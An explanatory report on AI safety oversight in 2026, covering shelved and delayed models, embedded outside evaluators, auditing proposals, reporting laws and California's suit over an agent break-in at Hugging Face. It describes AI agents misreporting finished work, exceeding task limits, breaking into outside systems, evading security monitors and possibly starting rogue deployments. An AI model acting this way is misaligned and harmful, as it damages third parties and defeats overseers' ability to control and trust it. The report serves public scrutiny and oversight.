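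A model's misreporting of its actions and its disregard for the limits of its task are both danger signals. The first could keep supervisors from noticing a serious mistake, and the second could lead the model to break into a computer system. They are also faults in a product, because a business won't want an agent that claims to have finished work it never did or that uses its access without permission.

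Altman seems to have taken the same view. According to Mowshowitz, he told CNBC that the decision was part of the normal course of business, because the model wouldn't have been good for users. If so, the decision is evidence that OpenAI checks its products, but only weak evidence of what it would do with a model that pleased its customers and endangered other people.

Altman's description may give the decision too little credit. Jain said that staying within a task's limits trades off against avoiding laziness, and that GPT-6.1 Astra was less lazy than earlier models. Some customers would have liked a model that kept going when it met an obstacle. OpenAI also had a competitive reason to release it, because Anthropic had launched Claude Opus 5.5 six days earlier and, in Mowshowitz's view, had a clear edge among the strongest models.

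OpenAI had other products ready. GPT-6 Astra was less than a month old, and the day after the announcement OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Sol, from its less powerful line. It hoped to save some of the work on the shelved model by reusing its base, the version that exists before reinforcement learning. By November it had released GPT-6.2 Astra. The decision probably left OpenAI without a competitor to Opus 5.5 for several weeks, which was a real setback but a much smaller one than abandoning a generation of models would have been.

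The announcement also came the day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump, and days after OpenAI had paused training. A release followed by another incident would have been embarrassing that week. Outsiders can't tell how much the timing mattered. They also can't tell how far the model fell short, because Jain described a standard without giving a number. Nor do they know whether GPT-6.2 Astra had to meet the same standard.

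### Anthropic's delay without an incident

Anthropic's decision to delay its next model was different because, by the company's account, no specific incident prompted it. Anthropic had decided by late October, and on 30 November Amodei announced that it had moved the start of pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of building a model, from November to January. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, he explained that Anthropic wanted "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety". He said the company would wait longer if it wasn't satisfied by January.

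*Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had also moved dozens of technical employees to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others. The company had postponed the full internal deployment of one model and found and fixed more than 18,000 security flaws, according to UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model*. The internal postponement matters because the 2026 break-ins happened during companies' own tests.

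Amodei called six weeks "substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he wrote that Anthropic had often given up revenue or much of its lead for its mission. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Mowshowitz accepts only part of this claim.

Several things limited the delay's harm to Anthropic's business. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that smaller research projects continued, which made up for part of the lost time. Anthropic also had new products to sell, having released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 three weeks before the announcement. And the delay was partly meant to prevent theft of the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it up. These are among Anthropic's most valuable property, so it would want to protect them even if it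 didn't care about safety.

Investors didn't seem to mind the delay. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% that day, although Tech Trenches points out that index funds had to buy them because the stock was joining a major index. The price had also fallen below its initial level the week before, so some recovery may have been likely anyway. One day's trading can't show that delays do a company no financial harm, but it suggests that a company can announce a short one without investors punishing it.

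Tech Trenches mainly objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see when training starts. That is mostly right, but the prospectus Anthropic filed on 26 October, before selling its shares to the public, provides a partial check. It disclosed a delay of more than a month, and a false statement there could have led to lawsuits, so Tech Trenches believes that Anthropic did delay something. Tech Trenches also notes that the prospectus listed the delay as a risk for investors, while the essay a month later presented it as leadership on safety.

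### When a warning didn't stop a release

xAI released Grok Code Fast 1 and OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, although each release seemed to break the developer's own rules. Both companies argued that the rule didn't apply to the model. Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, four days after METR reported that AI progress at the company had nearly doubled in speed.

Anthropic had a partial defence, because METR's estimate referred to a newer internal model. But Mowshowitz argues that the two models were close in ability, so Anthropic couldn't confidently say that using Mythos 5.2 internally left it below the threshold for acceleration. Delaying the public release would have done little to reduce that danger, which comes from Anthropic's own use of its models. The warning was a better reason to restrict internal use than to delay the release, and Anthropic later disclosed that it had postponed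 one model's internal deployment.

Critics could object to these releases because the companies had published their limits and their models' scores. A developer that published neither could release the same model without anyone noticing a conflict between the two.

### Why nobody can work out how often developers act

The table has more cases of restraint than of releases despite a warning, but this doesn't mean that developers usually act on alarming findings. It lists only findings that became public, and a company has more reason to announce a pause than to disclose that it ignored a warning.

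Suppose a company has 100 alarming findings in a year and acts on 20 of them. It discloses 18 of those, and leaks or incidents reveal 4 of the 80 it ignored. Outsiders see 22 findings and conclude that the company acts on 82% of its alarming findings, when the true figure is 20%. A second company acts on 80 of its 100 findings but fixes most problems quietly. Outsiders learn of 36 that it acted on and 8 that it ignored, which also gives 82%. The public record wouldn't distinguish the two companies, and neither would better results from either one.

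Developers' disclosures in 2026 differed depending on whether the developer or a reporter raised the result first. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* says Google reported in September that its Gemini model had hacked three companies in May, but only after the Wall Street Journal asked about it. The break-ins might otherwise still be secret. OpenAI published Sol's 56% rate of attempted attacks in the same post that introduced Astra, whose perfect score made the comparison good publicity.

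Companies also say little about their own restraint. Anthropic did not disclose that it had paused training environments until weeks after the incidents, and Amodei gave his account of how long Anthropic had held Mythos back only when a critic challenged him. Some developers may have cancelled dangerous models that nobody outside the company has heard of. They may also fix many faults during training without considering them incidents.

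Outsiders can find alarming behavior more easily when agents leave traces on other people's computers. In September the research lab Transluce described attempts to hack a Canadian government website that resembled earlier activity by OpenAI's agents, although it couldn't confidently attribute them to OpenAI. A worrying result on a biology test leaves no such trace, so the public record is probably most complete for hacking and least complete for biological weapons, where a mistake could kill the most people.

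### Before or after public harm

The best evidence that developers act on their own findings is Anthropic's decision in early 2026 to wait to release Mythos, even though customers would have wanted it, Anthropic led its rivals, and it had no public disaster to answer for. The next best is OpenAI's rating of Astra as Critical, because the outside tester's results would have supported a lower rating. The companies' responses have also become stronger, from adding filters to released models in 2025 to stopping training by late 2026.

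The best evidence for the opposite view is that both companies paused training in the summer only after break-ins at other organisations, though OpenAI's staff had seen warning signs weeks earlier. Fortune (2026) quotes roon, an OpenAI employee, urging the industry to pause "proactively" next time, before another loss of control. Anthropic also played down its models' hacks at first. Nathan Calvin, whose criticisms Mowshowitz lists, says it told Congress that they were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration", a statement it later withdrew. By September Anthropic was describing "motivated reasoning" in Mythos 5, which had held to the conclusion that it was in a simulation.

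Developers have sometimes acted before public harm occurred, as they did with Mythos and the 2025 models, but pauses in training have tended to come after it. Even Anthropic's delay of its next model followed a summer of break-ins, and was proactive only in that no new incident had prompted it.

The delay may become a better test if Anthropic isn't satisfied with its safety work in January and a rival has released a stronger model by then, because waiting longer would hurt the company much more than the first six weeks did.

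## Outside assessors and the terms on which they work

For most of the alarming results of 2026, the public has only the developer's account. An outside assessor can provide a second one, as METR did on the pace of AI progress at Anthropic. But assessors can't stop a release, and days later Anthropic still launched Mythos 5.2.

Developers don't always want outside assessments that could contradict them. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) defined these assessments as tests that "confirm or provide additional evidence to" claims about safety. An assessor hired on those terms might never look for a problem that the company has made no claim about. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that assessors try to disprove the developer's claims as well as verify them. Apollo is itself an outside assessor and studies whether models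 secretly work against their developers.

Until recently, outsiders usually tested only the finished model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that such tests could not have caught the behaviour behind the Hugging Face break-in, because that behaviour arose much earlier in development. The tests also don't cover the company's own precautions, such as whether it monitors every use of a model. Apollo proposes embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside the developer with access to its staff, models or systems.

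### What assessors were allowed to do in 2026

In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), the nonprofit METR studied whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR concluded that the agents plausibly could start a small one, but couldn't make it very hard to shut down.

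After the Hugging Face break-in, two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, investigated at OpenAI's offices. According to Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI over copyright, they were there for six days in total. They had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which Greenblatt said were often wrong or overconfident. The visit amounted to at most 18 person-days of work. Apollo's later agreement with OpenAI gives it six people for four months, or roughly 500 person-days.

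METR and Redwood also sent one researcher each to test OpenAI's internal monitoring from 21 July to 11 August. CNA reported that OpenAI staff accompanied the researchers on site and that their OpenAI-issued devices never left the building. The researchers found weaknesses in the monitoring. OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected the safeguards it was using, but METR and Redwood haven't verified this.

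In September, Dario Amodei promised to embed evaluators at Anthropic with access like an employee's, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Six METR employees had started at Anthropic by 15 October, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced pilots with Apollo, METR, and the research labs Transluce and Goodfire. The terms differ a lot, even for the same assessor.

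| Engagement | What the assessors could see | What the developer could keep out of the public report |
|---|---|---|
| METR at four developers, February to March | Their best internal models and private information about how they used AI | Any of its own confidential information |
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, July to August | Code, documents and some technical staff | Everything except a broad summary |
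| METR at Anthropic, from October | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk staff see | Narrow categories of information |
| Apollo at OpenAI, from November | Selected models, training data and approved staff | Confidential information, but not a finding just because it is unfavourable |
| Transluce at OpenAI, from December | A handful of models, selected tests and records of past runs | Confidential information and all results on models used only internally |

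### Who chooses the assessor and who pays

Each developer chose its own assessors. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that OpenAI must also approve the individual staff who take part, and can screen them for security risks and conflicts of interest. That is reasonable, since they will handle some of the company's most valuable secrets. Choosing the organisation gives a developer more influence over the result than approving its staff does.

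Suppose a model has a serious fault and each of four qualified assessors independently has a 30% chance of missing it. If somebody picks one at random, the chance of a clean report is 30%. If the company can find out informally what all four think and then hire the most reassuring one, the chance rises to 76%. Brundage and colleagues want audits to have standard terms that prevent companies from shopping around in this way.

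There's no sign that OpenAI or Anthropic did this. Mowshowitz, who often criticises OpenAI, calls its four choices good ones but has doubts about Goodfire, which will analyse the inner workings of models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers. He thinks this looks like contract work, and he cites a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying the firm for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly declined, so OpenAI hardly controls it, but its work for OpenAI is closer to consulting than to auditing.

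Payment is a more common problem. In September Anthropic hired Faculty, a specialist AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, to test its models and safeguards. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic said in the same announcement that pooled or government funding would be better. Accenture also makes money by helping businesses adopt AI, so it may not want to alarm its customers.

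Transluce is taking no payment from OpenAI for its pilot, though OpenAI pays for the computing power. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, which should make it less dependent on any one funder. But an assessor that takes no money from a developer still needs its permission to do further assessments. METR admitted that its need for good relationships with the companies had affected the Frontier Risk Report. It rarely pushed back on redactions, avoided inviting comparisons between companies, and left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant.

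METR deserves credit for admitting this, and it stands by its conclusions. But one reader of the report commented that "the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation." That seems right, and more funding for METR wouldn't change that imbalance.

### An experiment with auditors in Gujarat

Some of the best evidence on how to make auditors more independent comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. The state required the more polluting factories to hire an auditor, who measured their pollution and reported it to the regulator. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor, much as AI developers do now. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the regulator to test a different system and published the results in 2013.

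The researchers randomly divided the factories into two groups, one of which kept the old system. In the other, they randomly assigned an auditor to each factory and paid the auditors from a central fund, so an auditor had nothing to gain from pleasing the factory. Other inspectors went back to some of the factories and repeated the measurements, so an auditor who made up a reading might get caught.

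Under the old system, auditors tended to report pollution just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. Auditors in the new system reported more truthfully and were much less likely to pass a factory that was over the limit. The most important result is that the factories they audited then cut their pollution, which shows that more honest reports changed what the factories did as well as what the regulator knew.

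The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much random assignment would achieve without the central fund or the repeat measurements. The factories also had reason to respond to a bad audit because the regulator could punish them. An AI developer that gets a bad report from Apollo or Transluce may suffer some bad publicity, but neither organisation can fine it.

Some of the Gujarat system would be easy to copy. Developers could pay into a common fund in proportion to their revenue, and an independent body could use it to assign and pay assessors. Repeating the measurements would be harder, because two competent teams can test the same model and honestly disagree, as OpenAI and Sequitur did over GPT-6.2 Astra's biology skills. A repeat test could still catch an assessor that had barely tried. Random assignment also needs more assessors than the few that exist now, and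 those have different specialities, so Goodfire, for example, would be a poor choice to check for biological weapons risks.

### What an assessor can see

At Anthropic, METR's team has company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as the company's own risk assessors. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic encourages employees to share information with the team as they would with a colleague working on the same risks. Customer data, legally protected documents and model designs are off limits. Anthropic worries that evaluators, who may also work for its rivals, could leak the designs, but it says it will generally try to share them when a risk assessment really needs them.

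For METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), Anthropic let METR read five passages cut from the public version of its risk report, shared a draft of an internal review, and answered more than two dozen questions. This was much more access than METR had for its earlier reviews of Anthropic, which relied mostly on what the company sent. An assessor who can only ask questions can miss problems they don't know to ask about.

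The main objection to the new arrangement is that it is too small. Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators with the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, replied that banks get teams of examiners and decades of established procedure, while "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He would still rather have the six than nobody. The six evaluators will miss a lot, but so would 60, and they can choose where to look without telling Anthropic's staff in advance. Bank examiners also miss problems, as JPMorgan's regulator did in 2012.

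OpenAI's pilots are much narrower. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company as offering "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", such as source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on what each evaluation needs. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR had proposed a broader survey of misaligned behaviour. A second METR assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, depends on the two agreeing on its scope. Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's.

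Mowshowitz's most serious criticism is that none of the four pilots checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex was about whether it had, and an assessor who knew what safeguards OpenAI had in place when it released the model could have helped settle it.

### Which employees can talk

An employee can tell an assessor about a problem the assessor would never have thought to look for. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, says that only two of OpenAI's four assessors seem able to talk to employees. Apollo can talk freely only to employees OpenAI has approved. If anyone else approaches Apollo, it must tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. None of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages,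 where staff discuss their work.

These limits would have mattered in the summer, when the people responding to incidents at OpenAI didn't know what another team had already seen. An assessor who talked only to approved staff could easily have missed that team too. Someone reading Slack might have made the connection, although nobody has shown that the staff discussed it there.

Employees who have to go through OpenAI to speak to Apollo can't do so privately, and after the October dismissals some will probably decide not to speak at all. All three dismissed researchers have criticised the November terms. Mikita Balesni said that in his last week at the company he saw outside assessors bargaining over small improvements in access, and asked colleagues why this was necessary when Altman had already promised employee-like access. Tomek Korbak called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise that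 the company wants to quietly walk back."

OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It also said assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who runs this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving deep access to the tools and models that matter most for checking its safety claims.

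OpenAI is right that there are no standards, and Anthropic said the same in September. But Anthropic gave METR much broader access a month before OpenAI's announcement, so the lack of standards doesn't explain why OpenAI's terms are narrower. The dismissals may have made OpenAI more nervous about leaks, or it may have wanted to start small. Transluce and OpenAI plan to follow their six-week pilot with a longer assessment, with broader access, in early 2027. If OpenAI's terms are still this narrow after that, Korbak's explanation will look much more plausible.

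### Who controls the published report

Companies could drop out of METR's Frontier Risk Report before they approved the use of their confidential information, and METR would not reveal that they had done so. Readers therefore can't tell whether a fifth company took part and left when it saw its results. The four named companies couldn't veto the report itself, and METR called this a meaningful improvement on earlier agreements.

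The July and August pilot at OpenAI was worse in this respect. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary from which OpenAI could remove sensitive information. METR and Redwood weren't allowed to disclose what OpenAI had removed, so readers couldn't know whether the summary left out something important.

Both Anthropic and OpenAI initially sought significant control over what embedded evaluators could publish, according to Reuters. A person familiar with the talks said that Anthropic later became more flexible. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, and if METR thinks the company has removed too much, it can say so publicly without revealing the missing text. Anthropic's other assessors have weaker rights. SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, but needs the company's approval to publish. The public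 has the least independent evidence about biology, so this review most needs METR's terms. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom to publish afterwards.

Apollo Research has negotiated similar rights at OpenAI. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) describes Apollo's right to explain the limits of its work publicly as essential. Apollo can also report how OpenAI's redactions affect its conclusions. But it can publish information learned from an OpenAI employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This protects OpenAI from gossip and honest mistakes. It also lets the company delay an embarrassing finding, although Apollo may disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm something.

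These rights to complain matter because a company that can remove text secretly has little to lose by removing too much. If the assessor can say that a redaction hid important evidence, readers will suspect the worst, as the buyers in Grossman's apple example do when a seller is vague. But the assessor has to be willing to use the right, and METR's experience suggests that assessors will often hesitate.

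### The proposal for frontier AI auditing

Brundage and colleagues want to replace these private deals with a profession similar to financial auditing. Miles Brundage used to lead OpenAI's policy research and founded AVERI, an auditing institute, in January 2026, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). His proposal has 47 co-authors, including people from METR, Apollo and Transluce. They know the work well, but their organisations would gain from a rule requiring every developer to have an auditor.

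Auditors would examine the whole company, including its security, its internal use of AI and how it makes safety decisions, and would choose their own tests instead of just checking the company's. Each audit would have one of four AI Assurance Levels, which show how much confidence readers should have in it. At level 1, the best current practice when the proposal appeared, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At level 2 they see more confidential information, rely less on the company's word and look more closely at risks across the company. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for all frontier developers and level 2 soon for the leading ones. METR's work at Anthropic is probably moving towards level 2, while OpenAI's pilots are too narrow to reach it.

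At level 4, auditors could rule out that the company had deceived them about anything important. Levels 3 and 4 aren't yet possible, and the authors want governments, charities and developers to pay for the research needed to make them possible. Until then, even a good audit depends partly on the company's honesty. A public label showing how much would be an improvement, because "independently audited" could otherwise mean almost anything.

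Audits also go out of date. Brundage and colleagues accept that a conclusion could become misleading within days or weeks as a company changes its models, so they want each audit to list the assumptions it depends on and to lapse when one of them stops being true. Auditors would review major releases and serious incidents as they happened and monitor some systems automatically.

Cost is the weakest objection to outside audits, at least for the biggest companies. Anthropic's planned investment with Accenture is at least $200 million a year, about 0.3% of the revenue it was reportedly earning in the summer. A developer with little revenue might be unable to afford the same audit. Delay is probably a bigger problem, since a company that releases a new model every few weeks won't want to wait for an auditor.

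Secrecy is a better objection to outside assessment. Reuters reported that developers fear evaluators will take their secrets to rivals, and METR works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI. METR has tried to address this by keeping its team at Anthropic separate from its other researchers, including those who work with Anthropic on different projects. It also disclosed two security incidents of its own in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key that gave access to publicly available models, and in the other they probed its public systems. METR believes the attackers got nothing sensitive, but holding several developers' secrets makes it an attractive target.

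Technology may eventually help with outside assessment. Google DeepMind researchers have described tests in which "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts", so a developer cannot train its model to pass them. A method that let an assessor check a claim without seeing the confidential information behind it would do more to reassure developers.

The shortage of assessors is the hardest problem, because the obvious solutions to the other problems make it worse. Brundage and colleagues want people to wait before moving between an AI company and an auditor. But people who know enough to test these models have probably already worked with the companies, so a long waiting period would make auditors more independent but harder to find. The proposal would also license auditors by speciality and create a body to audit them, similar to the one that oversees American accounting firms, so that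 rapid growth doesn't fill the profession with people who only follow checklists. Training auditors will take years, while developers are already releasing models.

None of this gives an auditor the power to stop a model. Apollo warns that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if their findings have little influence on developers' decisions. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to send their full reports to company boards and sometimes to regulators, who could act on them. Transluce will send its unredacted findings to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which can halt a release. Transluce can also complain to the committee about its access. For the first time, the committee should get detailed evidence about OpenAI's safety tests from outside the company. But Transluce can't publish evidence about models that OpenAI uses only internally, so in those cases the public won't know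 what the committee was told or whether it acted.

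## What the law makes developers report and who can stop them

An outside assessor sees only what its agreement with the developer allows. Governments can demand more, and by December 2026 the European Union and three American states had passed laws that make developers report certain dangers. None of these laws requires official approval before a developer releases a model, unlike the FDA's rules for new drugs.

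California's law is the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) set the final wording of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. Illinois followed in July 2026 with the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, or SB 315. In Europe, the main duties come from Article 55 of the AI Act, and a voluntary 2025 code of practice explains how to meet them.

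| | California | New York | Illinois | EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, audits from 2028 | August 2025, fines from August 2026 |
| What triggers a report | "Critical safety incident" | The same | The same | "Serious incident" |
| Deadline | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from reasonable belief | 72 hours from reasonable belief | "Without undue delay", or 2 to 15 days under the code |
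| Who receives it | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general | EU AI Office, sometimes national authorities |
| Whistleblower protection | Staff who manage these risks | None in the act | Staff who manage these risks | EU whistleblower directive |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
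| Power to halt a model | None | None | None | Commission can demand its withdrawal from the market |

The states also set a 24-hour deadline for telling the police or another suitable authority if an incident puts lives at imminent risk.

### What counts as an incident

The three state laws share a definition of a critical safety incident, which covers four kinds of event. The first two are theft of or tampering with a model's weights, and loss of control of a model, when either leads to death or injury. The third is harm from a "catastrophic risk", meaning a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or doing more than $1 billion of damage. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe, unless the deception happens in a test designed to elicit it.

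Only the deception part can give early warning, because the other parts apply only after harm has happened. A test result showing that a model could help someone make a virus isn't an incident under any of the parts.

The laws treat test results separately and give the developer more control over them. A developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a summary of its risk assessments when it releases a model. It must also send the state a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. California lets the developer choose a different "reasonable schedule", while New York's office must agree to any change. Some flagship models now last only about two months, so a quarterly summary could easily describe a model that the company no longer uses.

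### The Hugging Face break-in as a test

The break-in at Hugging Face in July is a good test of these laws because it was serious, it happened during internal testing, and the dates are public.

The EU's AI Act may not have covered the model that mattered most in the Hugging Face breach. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* points out that the Article 55 duties begin when a company puts a model on the market, and OpenAI mainly blames a research model that it never released. The Act mainly regulates products and exempts research and development done before a product reaches the market. That exemption makes sense for products that can't hurt anyone outside the factory before they go on sale, but OpenAI's agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers even though OpenAI had never sold the model.

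OpenAI might still have owed Europe a report, because CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that one of the two models involved had been released. OpenAI has signed the code of practice, which allows five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. But the European Commission couldn't fine anyone under these rules until 2 August, three weeks after the break-in.

The state laws, by contrast, define a frontier model by the computing power used to train it (more than 10^26 operations), so they cover a powerful research model whether or not anyone can buy it. But the break-in injured nobody and almost certainly did less than $1 billion of damage, so under them it would count as an incident only if the agents had deceived OpenAI.

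The break-in was probably reportable. METR and Redwood found that the agents had evaded automated security checks at both companies, and the test was meant to measure hacking, not deception. However, the agents put less effort into avoiding humans, and OpenAI could argue that evading a filter isn't deceiving a developer, or that the behaviour didn't show a higher risk of catastrophe. The developer makes that judgement first, and nobody in government will know to question it unless the break-in becomes public some other way.

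When a reporting deadline starts matters as much as its length. OpenAI linked the break-in to its models on 20 July, so California's 15 days would have run until 4 August. New York's 72 hours start when the developer learns enough to reasonably believe that an incident has happened. OpenAI staff found on 5 July that agents had taken administrator control of an internal service. If New York's law had been in force, and if that discovery was enough to start the 72 hours, OpenAI would have had to report by 8 July, three days before the break-in began.

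A court would have to decide whether OpenAI "learned" something that only its on-call staff knew. Courts generally treat a company as knowing what its employees learn through their jobs. If that rule applied here, developers would have a strong reason to pass warnings up quickly.

The public can't tell whether OpenAI reported the break-in under SB 53, because California exempts these reports from its public records law. The state's first anonymised summary isn't due until 2027.

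### Who can stop a model

No state can halt a model under these laws. In California, only the attorney general can sue over a violation, for a penalty of up to $1 million each time. At Anthropic's reported revenue in the summer of 2026, that is about eight minutes of sales. Europe's maximum fine of 3% of annual revenue would be about $2 billion for the same company.

New York and Illinois bar large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a disclosure statement on file. New York's statement lists only the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts, with nothing about safety, and the penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day. New York's office can also write new rules, including extra reporting requirements, so its law could become stricter without another vote.

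The Commission can ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and can fine one that refuses. But this power applies to models on the market, so it comes too late for a model that is dangerous during testing.

Under the state laws, a large developer that breaks its published safety framework can be fined, so California could in principle have asked a court to settle the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex. But a company can limit what it promises. OpenAI left its rule about halting development out of the framework it wrote to meet these laws, so a state would probably find that rule harder to enforce. A developer may also weaken its framework later, though it must publish its reasons within 30 days if the change is material.

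From 2028, Illinois will require an outside auditor to examine each year whether a large developer has followed its framework, a check that none of OpenAI's current pilots includes. Illinois is the first state to require this, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The auditor must see unredacted documents, neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and payment can't depend on the result. But the developer still chooses and pays the auditor, as the factories in Gujarat did under the old system.

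In June 2026, the federal government had Anthropic's Fable 5 taken offline, though not under any of these laws. Earlier that month, Trump had signed an order for the government to vet the most advanced models for up to a month before release, with voluntary participation (Newsday, 2026). The framework for these reviews is confidential, and in September a coalition letter from ARI (2026), an advocacy group, asked Trump to publish it. Officials may need to keep some tests secret, but that doesn't explain why developers and the public can't both know the standard a model has to meet.

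A federal law could also override all three state laws. The law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that New York's law is in tension with the Trump administration's wish for a single national law.

### Which staff the laws protect

SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer can't punish them for telling the attorney general, a federal authority, or someone at the company with authority over them or the problem, if they have good reason to believe that a catastrophic risk poses a specific and substantial danger. If an employee shows that a warning contributed to their dismissal, the developer must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also have an anonymous internal reporting channel, give monthly updates to the employee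 who made the report, and inform the directors about reports every quarter.

This might have helped in May and June before the break-in, when staff had noticed the agents but leaders hadn't understood. It would do less for the three researchers OpenAI dismissed in October. The law doesn't cover messages to an outside assessor like METR or to a journalist. Mikita Balesni had discussed his proposal with a board member and an executive, which is closer to what the law protects. He would still have to show that the conversations were about a specific danger and contributed to his dismissal. OpenAI denies any connection.

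Illinois has similar protections. New York's act has none, so staff there must rely on the state's general whistleblower law.

### What the White House accord leaves to the companies

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and six companies signed in September 2026, adds no legal requirement, and Trump called it "morally binding" (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Each company agreed to monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an outside auditor or evaluator, and give an independent board committee oversight of all this.

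The accord covers training, which Europe's rules may not, and asks companies to ensure their models don't "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". But Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it doesn't create a common auditor or set a testing method. The companies will meet to write the standards themselves. The wording quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) has the auditors report to the board committee and doesn't require anyone to tell the government. A company could therefore release a model its auditor had called dangerous without breaking the accord.

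The accord is useful to Congress, which could start from commitments that the companies have already accepted. The accord itself says it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". Lawyers can also use it, because a company that publicly promises safety controls and doesn't have them may be deceiving its customers.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the federal ban on unfair and deceptive business practices. An official confirmed to Reuters in September that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deception, but it can get a binding order and seek penalties if the company violates that order. It could therefore make a developer's voluntary promise enforceable, but only after the developer had broken that promise.

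### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the break-in. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) describes two claims, both under laws older and more general than SB 53. The first is that OpenAI broke the Unfair Competition Law by misleading people about the safety of its testing and by letting agents into other organisations' systems. The second is that its testing was a public nuisance, meaning it endangered a considerable number of people.

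These claims cover the research model that Europe's rules may not cover, because a company can create a nuisance with something it never sells. The suit is also more likely than the state's AI law to stop dangerous testing, since California wants a court order as well as money. The state is asking for $2,500 per violation. If the court counted one violation for each of 80 incidents, each defendant would owe only $200,000, but the court could count many more violations if it treated every misleading statement separately.

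Bonta called the break-in "only one of 80 known incidents". According to the complaint, OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. These are OpenAI's own reports, not 80 confirmed attacks, and many may have been minor. But the complaint describes some serious ones, such as agents reaching non-public data on Australian government websites in June.

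OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, told CBS News that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major developer has found. He is right that Anthropic's and Google's models had also hacked other companies. But OpenAI's break-in involved about 700 agents and followed weeks of warnings, so it was reasonable for the state to start with OpenAI. No court has ruled on either claim.

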